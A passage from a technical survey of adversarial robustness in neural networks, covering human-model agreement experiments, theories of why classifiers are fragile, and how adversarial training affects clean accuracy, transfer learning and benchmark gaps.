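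−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x),

where f₁ and f₂ are the class probabilities of the two models. This is low only if one model is confident that the picture shows A and the other is confident that it shows B. They used eight classes and kept the three most divisive images for each combination of models and classes, which made 1,008 in all. Sixty people then judged the images, choosing between the same two classes. Ten people saw each image.

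Each of the four models matched individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made so that it and another model would disagree. The majority choice among the other people who saw the image predicted those same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the models matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The way the images were selected explains part of this. The two models always gave opposite answers, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four models had to be about 50% whatever people chose. Selection did not determine how the matches were divided between the models. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the models, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. No model stood out in the real experiment, which shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than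 the others. It does not show that robust models generally recognise objects no better than chance.

Models that had no part in making the images give a fairer estimate of the gap. When the researchers tested each of the four models on images made to split the other three, agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Seventeen other robust models matched individual people's choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, averaging 67.3%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, 14 points above that average.

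The choice of pictures may still affect this comparison, because pictures that two robust models classify differently are probably hard for similar models too. The researchers had no way to search for pictures that two particular people would classify differently. The gap could therefore be smaller on ordinary photographs. Among the 17 models, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement with people.

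### Evidence that robust models are closer to human vision

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether changes that fool a network also fool people, and obtained a more favourable result. They used PGD to alter ImageNet pictures of animals, guided by either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as "dog" or "crab".

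The largest changes in the main tests had an ℓ2 length of 30, or about 20 steps out of 255 in every pixel value. Random noise of that size does not stop people recognising the object, and changes designed to fool the ordinary network also had little effect on them. But when the changes were designed using a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target category, within the same size limit, had no such effect.

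People were still harder to mislead than a robust network, typically needing a change about twice as large to be misled equally often. Changes guided by a network trained with a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less than those guided by the network trained with a budget of 3, so more robust training did not bring networks steadily closer to people.

Gaziv and colleagues tested changes that strongly affect a robust network's answers, and people often responded to them too. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which two robust networks disagree, so at most one of them can agree with people. Both results would occur if robust networks share much of human vision but each makes its own errors. Adversarial training also constrains a network's answers only close to its training photographs, and the generated pictures did not have to be close to any photograph.

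Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks, so their study cannot show whether adversarial training moved the models closer to human judgments or further from them. They cite an earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks in the same way on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In that experiment, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network.

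## From 2018: explanations of why networks are vulnerable

Adversarial training can bring a network's answers closer to people's, but it does not explain why ordinary networks are so easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity in 2014. From 2018, researchers looked for causes in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, in the training data, and in the way networks store information. Better training methods could repair a flaw in the network, but if the cause is a property of the data, developers might have to choose between accuracy and robustness.

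### Rare errors that are close to everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem in which the correct answer is always known. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions, and a network has to classify points by sphere. After training on 50 million points, a small network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then ran PGD but kept each point on its own sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. PGD found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

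Suppose a network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions. The researchers proved that, however the errors are arranged, the average distance from a random point to the nearest one is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles it, to 0.21.

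The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever pole we choose. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere in 500 dimensions therefore starts only about 0.10 above the equator, close to most points. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and the errors were about as far from the other points as this limit allows.

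The theorem doesn't cover a network that makes no errors. One of the three designs always has an ellipsoid as its boundary, and with unlimited training data it learned a perfect one. With a million training points, it still made no errors on 20 million random tests, but the ellipsoid was too short or too long to separate the spheres along well over half of its 500 axes. These faults cancel out on random points, but an attacker can move a point towards the faulty axes. So for the spheres, the only way to make a network much more robust is to reduce its ordinary errors.

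On MNIST, unlike on the spheres, a real network's errors were much closer to the data than geometry requires. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so training could improve its robustness without first improving its accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

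### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which are points in an n-dimensional cube. Take any classifier, and a class that it assigns to at most half of the cube. With at least the following probability, a random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε:

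1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

Here U is the highest probability density of the class, relative to the density of images spread evenly over the cube. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is above 99.9% for every classifier.

However, images spread evenly over the cube would look like television static, and real classes are far more concentrated. If each pixel value in a class stays within half of its range, then U is at least 2³⁰⁷² for images of CIFAR-10's size, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, far above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A classifier could also get around the theorem by answering "don't know" over most of the cube, although an attacker could still push ordinary images into that region.

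Giving images more pixels does not necessarily make them harder to defend. Shafahi and colleagues showed this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many dimensions but no new information. They proved that the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier exactly doubles, as does the ℓ2 length of the image itself, so the change needed stays the same relative to the image.

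Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicted. The researchers therefore attributed the ordinary networks' extra weakness to their training method. CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks for 56 by 56 digits, although both kinds of image have about 3,100 values. The researchers attributed this difference to the greater complexity of photographs.

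Experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) find that vulnerability grows with dimension. This need not contradict the theorem about enlarged digits, which concerns the best possible classifier, not the ones that training usually produces. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric argument to untrained convolutional networks with random weights.

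If geometry limits robustness, no training method can exceed that limit, though simplifying the images might help if it keeps the information the classifier needs. Nobody knows the limit for real photographs because their exact probability distribution is unknown.

### One strong clue and 10,000 weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause of vulnerability in the data. In their model of the data, the label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y in, say, 95% of cases and −y in the rest, and many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

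Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Each alone is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. Their average still has a mean of 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. This shift is tiny compared with the normal variation of a single feature, but it moves the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

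Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust in this example. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. One that is 99% accurate therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 76%.

The proof compares inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. Without an attacker, disagreement nearly always means that the strong feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so it must usually follow the weak features. But an attacker can shift the weak features of the other 95% of inputs to produce exactly the same kind of disagreement. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. It therefore classifies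 at most a fifth of the 95% correctly, or 19% of all inputs.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the most accurate classifier is itself fragile. With slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.04), the researchers proved that ordinary training of a linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. They saw a similar pattern in a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training on only the pixels that predicted the label well gave a fairly robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

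Two papers object to applying this model to photographs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack does not always produce a proper adversarial example. If the strong feature already points to the wrong class and the attacker reverses the weak ones, all the features point to that class, and such an input nearly always does belong to it. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) points out that the classes in real image collections hardly overlap. Even if very similar images with different labels exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets, so the trade-off there is "not intrinsic". The model does show that fragile features can cause vulnerability, but experiments are needed to find out whether real images contain such features.

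### Training on labels that look wrong

The same research group then ran such an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For an image x with label y, which is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. The average of the weak features in the example above is useful but not robust, because an attacker can reverse it.

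To see whether photographs contain useful, non-robust features, they built a training set as follows:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Make a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for every image, and train a new network on the results alone.

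The labels look wrong to a person. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise that happened to cause errors in one network, the new network would learn nothing useful about real cats. The table shows the new network's accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The simplified ImageNet has a few broad classes, such as "dog" and "fish".

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
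|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most striking. Every altered dog in that training set might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing on CIFAR-10, so the faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

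Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically just before its final layer. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, only the features that the adversarially trained network used should predict it.

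Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and adversarial test images, though it was less accurate than the network that had guided the process. When an ordinary network guided the process instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The results were the same when the new network had a different design, so the images did not simply encode one network's weights.

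This could also explain transfer. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same fragile features, so a change that reverses those features will fool both. The researchers trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

On this account, ordinary training produces fragile networks because it rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Designers have to discourage the fragile patterns through adversarial training or remove them from the data. Doing so does not always reduce accuracy. The researchers describe two classes that a classifier could separate perfectly and robustly, although standard loss functions produce an accurate but fragile boundary.

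### Features, bugs or artifacts

Other researchers tested these claims in a published exchange. Gabriel Goh measured how much the visible features could have helped in the version with random targets and found that they accounted for a small part of the accuracy. This affects the 63.3% result more than the 43.7% result, because the visible features point to the wrong class in the version with fixed targets.

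Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. Training on them did not produce a good classifier, so they fooled the original network without using patterns that help with real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not depend on these features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. Removing non-robust features from the training data would not necessarily remove these bugs.

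*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, by the philosopher Buckner (2020), suggests that some non-robust features may be artifacts, like the flare a camera lens adds to a photograph. Flare helps predict that a bright light is nearby, but it comes from the camera, not the scene. Similarly, a pattern could help a network classify new images without being a property of cats or dogs. The relabelling experiment shows that the patterns are useful for prediction, but not whether they belong to the animals or arise from the way networks process pictures.

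### Superposition

The feature explanation does not account for how a small change to the pixels can have such a large effect inside a network. In 2025, two groups attributed this effect to superposition. A network represents a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction among the values in one of its layers. A layer with 500 values can have only 500 directions at right angles to one another. If the network needs to represent more features than that, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others.

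If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. But suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An attacker who changes each of them by 0.05 in the harmful direction shifts the reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Many small effects add up, as in the linear explanation, but here the overlaps determine which changes are harmful.

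Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 values and then restore them. These networks use more superposition when each feature is active less often, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features were active in the data. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement matters as well as the amount. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

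Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's values from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, but a robust network's values may also be easier to rebuild because the network ignores more detail. They also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did in the network's last stage, which fits an attack that exploits many overlaps at once.

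Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the theory to predict individual attacks. Each input in their artificial task contains one group of numbers per class, and the right class is the one whose group has the largest sum, so the researchers can check whether a change to the input alters the right answer. The network must pass the input through a layer with fewer values than there are classes, which forces the classes to overlap.

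For a linear network of this kind, the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attacks that PGD found pointed almost exactly this way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match and random directions gave 0). When the layer had one value for each class, so that no overlap was necessary, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples.

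The theory also predicts that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features in the same way. When the features in the data were independent, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations made the networks' arrangements nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and compared each attack's side effects on the other classes with the side effects predicted from the overlaps. When the layer had two values, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten values, one per class, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on that network, so they must have relied mostly on something other than overlap in the narrow layer. The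 researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary.

Both studies imply that robustness may require a larger network. If superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, a network without superposition needs more dimensions to store the same features. Stevinson and colleagues also warn that weight decay, which penalizes large weights to improve ordinary accuracy, could create a weakness for attackers to exploit. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

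### How far a network's classes extend

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) return to geometry, but measure the network's classes instead of the image space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence is high enough.

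They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One measure, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. Another measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images.

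Their explanation is that a set extending in almost every direction comes close to every image, so an image of a dog is never far from one that the network classifies as a cat. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The directions in which the ellipsoid does not extend contribute (D − d)/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point. With D = 3,072, this contribution is about 509 when d = 20 and 2 when d = 3,060.

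Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random images were further from those sets. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Most samples looked like noise to people, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced some recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140.

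The correlation does not show that high dimension causes vulnerability, because adversarial training could affect both. The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. In a fragile network, a tiny change to random noise is enough to reach 90% confidence, so the samples stay close to the original noise, which varies in every direction. In a robust network, the search has to change the noise more, so the samples keep less of it. Fragility, whatever its cause, could therefore raise the measured dimension.

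The ellipsoid model has a different weakness, which is that the number of dimensions alone does not determine how far a set is from most images. A tiny ball extends in all 3,072 dimensions and is still far from most images. If the network's output varies continuously, every set defined by a confidence above 90% also extends in all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to any pixel keeps the confidence above 90%. The measurements therefore describe how the samples spread out. The model also does not explain how training shapes the real sets.

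Salvatore and colleagues propose that training should reduce the dimension of these sets, but none of the 18 networks was trained with that aim. An experiment could train a network to reduce the dimension directly, without using adversarial examples. If that network resisted attacks, the result would be much stronger evidence than the correlation that the dimension matters.

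## From 2019: what adversarial training does to ordinary accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proposed that ordinary networks rely on fragile but useful patterns. If so, adversarial training should reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs by discouraging those patterns. The first adversarial training, however, slightly lowered the error on unaltered MNIST images. Later results on photographs were worse. *FreeLB* by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) reported that image researchers widely expected adversarial training to reduce accuracy, by as much as 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues found that it improved accuracy in language models, and a group at Google soon obtained gains on ImageNet too.

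### Virtual adversarial training

One earlier method had aimed at accuracy from the start. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) proposed virtual adversarial training in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) tested it more widely in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. The method assumes that inputs close to each other usually have the same label, so a network's output should change little around any input. It looks for the small change r* that alters the output most, whether or not the new output is wrong:

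r* = argmax over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of D[ p(y | x), p(y | x + r) ].

Here p(y | x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. Training minimises

(loss on the labelled inputs) + α·(average of D[ p(y | x), p(y | x + r*) ] over all inputs).

The added term does not depend on the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled data. TRADES later used a very similar term to make image classifiers robust.

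Finding r* takes an extra step because, as in TRADES, the gradient is zero at the unaltered input. Near r = 0, D is about ½rᵀHr, where the matrix H describes how sharply D curves in each direction. The worst change points in the direction of greatest curvature. To find this direction, the method takes a tiny step in a random direction, calculates the gradient there, and uses it as the new direction. This has the same effect as multiplying the original direction by H. For example, if the curvature is 9 along one axis and 1 along another, a starting direction of (0.71, 0.71) becomes (0.99, 0.11). One such step was enough in practice, so training takes at most about three times as much computation as usual.

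The table shows test errors after ordinary training, after training with random changes of a fixed length, and after virtual adversarial training. In the last three rows, the network also trained on the remaining images without their labels. SVHN is a collection of photos of house numbers.

| Labelled training images | Ordinary | Random changes | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
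| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

When all the labels were available, random changes alone produced more than half of the improvement on MNIST and over two-fifths of it on CIFAR-10. Noise can therefore improve ordinary accuracy even though it gives little protection against attacks. The direction of the changes mattered much more when labels were scarce. In that case, the added term pushes the boundary between classes out of dense groups of unlabelled images and into the gaps between them, so a few labels can determine the class of a whole group.

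### AdvProp and separate statistics

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) first confirmed that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized image classifier, was 81.7% accurate after ordinary training and 78.2% accurate after training only on PGD examples. It reached 81.5% when trained on PGD examples first and clean images afterward. With the same schedule, the larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, slightly above the 84.5% from ordinary training.

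Xie and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of image interfered with each other in batch normalisation. This step replaces each value z inside the network with (z − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of training images. At test time, the network uses averages of μ and σ collected during training.

Suppose, for example, that a value averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. After normalisation, the average is −0.71 for clean images and 0.71 for adversarial ones, instead of 0 for both, and the spread within each group shrinks by almost a third.

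Their method, AdvProp, keeps a separate set of normalisation statistics for each group:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack them with PGD, using the adversarial set of statistics.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the main set, and the adversarial images through it with the other set.
3. Add the two losses and update the network's weights, which both groups share.
4. After training, discard the adversarial set.

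The table compares ordinary training with two ways of training on both kinds of image. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 4/255.

| Network | Ordinary | Both kinds, shared statistics | Both kinds, separate statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

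For the ResNets, separating the statistics turned a loss of accuracy into a gain. EfficientNet-B7 gained almost as much with shared statistics, so sharing them does not always cause a loss. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn to represent clean and adversarial images in similar ways. But ResNet-200 is also large and still lost accuracy, so the network's design probably matters too.

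Separate statistics helped EfficientNet-B7 more on difficult images. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, its accuracy was 37.7% after ordinary training, 40.4% with shared statistics and 44.7% with separate ones. The larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ordinary ImageNet with AdvProp and 84.8% without it. The higher score was the best at the time for a network trained without extra data. EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp also beat a network with about nine times as many parameters that had been pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

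The gain takes a lot of computation. With a five-step attack, AdvProp needs about seven gradient calculations per batch instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that the original method's accuracy dropped sharply, to 66.8%, when training was limited to 15 passes through the data to save computation.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers usually normalise each image separately, so adversarial images cannot distort the statistics of clean ones. Herrmann and colleagues developed pyramid adversarial training for these networks. It sums changes at several scales, from coarse ones that shift whole patches of the image together to fine ones that alter individual pixels.

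*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reduced the computation this required by learning one pattern for the entire training set instead of attacking each image separately. Each training step updates the pattern with gradients it already calculates. In one comparison, the original method raised accuracy by 0.62 points to 73.52% in 36.5 hours, and the universal version raised it by 1.97 points to 74.87% in 26.6 hours. The universal version gained only 0.3 to 0.4 points in a setting where ordinary training already reached about 79.8%.

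Whether adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy can depend on whether the changes are fine or broad. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) trained ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, on ImageNet with adversarial changes of up to 2/255. Changes restricted to fine detail raised accuracy by one point from 82.0%, while changes restricted to broad, smooth patterns did not improve it. The network trained on fine changes also became better at using fine detail in images.

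### Small changes to word vectors

Zhu and colleagues make small adversarial changes to a text's word vectors instead of its words. The altered vectors usually match no real word, but this doesn't matter if the only aim is better training.

The FreeLB method saves computation by reusing gradients. PGD training uses only the final altered input to train the weights, but each step of the attack can also produce a gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over all the steps and makes one update at the end. The model therefore trains on changes of several sizes.

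SMART, by Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), instead adds a penalty like that of virtual adversarial training, based on the largest change in output that a tiny change to the word vectors can cause. A second penalty keeps each update from changing the model's answers too much. Both groups applied their methods during fine-tuning, when a model already trained on a huge amount of text is trained further on a particular task.

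The table shows scores on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of nine language tests. In RTE, as in MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In CoLA it decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive.

| Task | Training examples | BERT-base: ordinary, SMART | RoBERTa-large: ordinary, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 63.5, 71.2 | 86.6, 88.1 |
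| CoLA | 8,500 | 54.7, 59.1 | 68.0, 71.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.9, 93.0 | 96.4, 96.8 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.5, 85.6 | 90.2, 90.6 |

The gains are largest on the small tasks, where a model can easily overfit, but scores on those tasks also vary most between training runs. On RTE, FreeLB's gain of 1.5 points is about as large as the variation between random seeds.

The SMART results on RTE are weaker evidence for adversarial training than they seem. When Jiang and colleagues removed the adversarial term and kept the limit on updates, BERT still scored 70.8. With the adversarial term but no limit on updates, it scored 71.2. Either method alone produced almost the entire gain, which suggests that the gain came mainly from stabilising fine-tuning. The adversarial term mattered more on MNLI, where BERT scored 84.8 without it, close to the 84.5 from ordinary fine-tuning, and 85.4 without the limit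 on updates.

SMART also improved accuracy on the questions that Nie and colleagues had collected by paying people to fool language models. RoBERTa-large, trained only on those questions, got 51.9% of the test questions right after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.9% with SMART.

### Robust networks as a starting point for new tasks

A network that loses accuracy on its original task may still have learned something useful for other tasks. In transfer learning, developers take a network trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and adapt it to a task with less data. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 other collections of images.

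They first kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its internal features. The best robust network had higher average accuracy than the best ordinary network on all 12 collections, although by less than 0.3 points on three of them. It scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, it scored 81.2%, compared with 60.1%.

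The advantage was smaller when all the weights could change. The robust networks were ahead on nine collections, level on one and slightly behind on two. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.7%, compared with 97.7%. They also worked better as the starting point for networks that locate objects in pictures.

Networks that are more accurate on ImageNet usually transfer better, but robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues separated the effects of accuracy and robustness on transfer. Among networks trained with the same ε, those more accurate on ImageNet transferred better, but robustness also helped. One network design scored 73.7% on ImageNet and 96.1% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. After adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3, it scored 56.8% on ImageNet but 97.3% on CIFAR-10.

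The best budget, ε, was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suggest that networks trained with a large ε learn to ignore fine detail that some tasks require. CIFAR images have little fine detail because they are small, and the researchers had to enlarge them to the size of ImageNet photographs. To test this explanation, they shrank the images in all 12 collections to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The effect of ε then became much more similar across the collections.

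Robust networks also have gradients that are easier for people to interpret. When Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient with respect to the input as an image, it looked like noise for an ordinary network but tended to follow edges and other visible parts of the object for a robust one. People can also roughly reconstruct an image from a robust network's internal features. These findings fit the idea that adversarial training replaces fragile patterns with visible ones, which may be more useful for new tasks, but Salman and colleagues say the reason robust networks transfer better is still unknown.

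Starting from a robust network may help most when data are scarce. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) found that adapting a robust ImageNet network to a new task always gave better accuracy on unaltered images than adversarial training on that task. With very few images per class, the adapted network was also more robust.

### How much accuracy robust classifiers lose

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy, but they seldom report how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. Bunzel (2026) collected these missing comparisons in *VanillaBench* for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. The table shows the robust models' average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

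| Ranking | Models | Gap to the same or a similar design | Gap to exactly the same design | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

Comparing with the best ordinary model exaggerates the effect of adversarial training, because that model usually has a different design and may have trained on far more data. Comparing similar designs is fairer, but Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models and used a stand-in for 94 others. For example, Bunzel compared the large network WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8.

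At least one of these stand-ins seems to be wrong. The top-ranked CIFAR-100 model is 75.13% accurate on clean images, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points behind its stand-in, which would then be 95.34% accurate. He lists exactly that accuracy for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. WideResNet-28-10, another ordinary network from the same family, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap about 5.6 points. The average of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The 14.0-point figure for exact matches does not have this problem, but it comes from only ten models.

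Even exact matches do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The ordinary accuracies come from published results, so the two versions of a network may have trained for different lengths of time or with different data augmentation. About a quarter of the robust models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking also used extra training data, which probably makes the gap look smaller.

### Methods that reduce the loss

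TRADES lets developers choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Another approach combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method that does this, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model in Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 ranking, at 4.27 points.

Mixing the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one can help. In an invented example, the combined output is 0.3 times the ordinary classifier's probabilities plus 0.7 times the robust one's.

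- On an attacked image, the ordinary classifier gives a wrong class 0.99 and the correct one 0.01. The robust classifier gives the correct class 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1. The combined probabilities are about 0.42 for the correct class and 0.37 for the wrong one.
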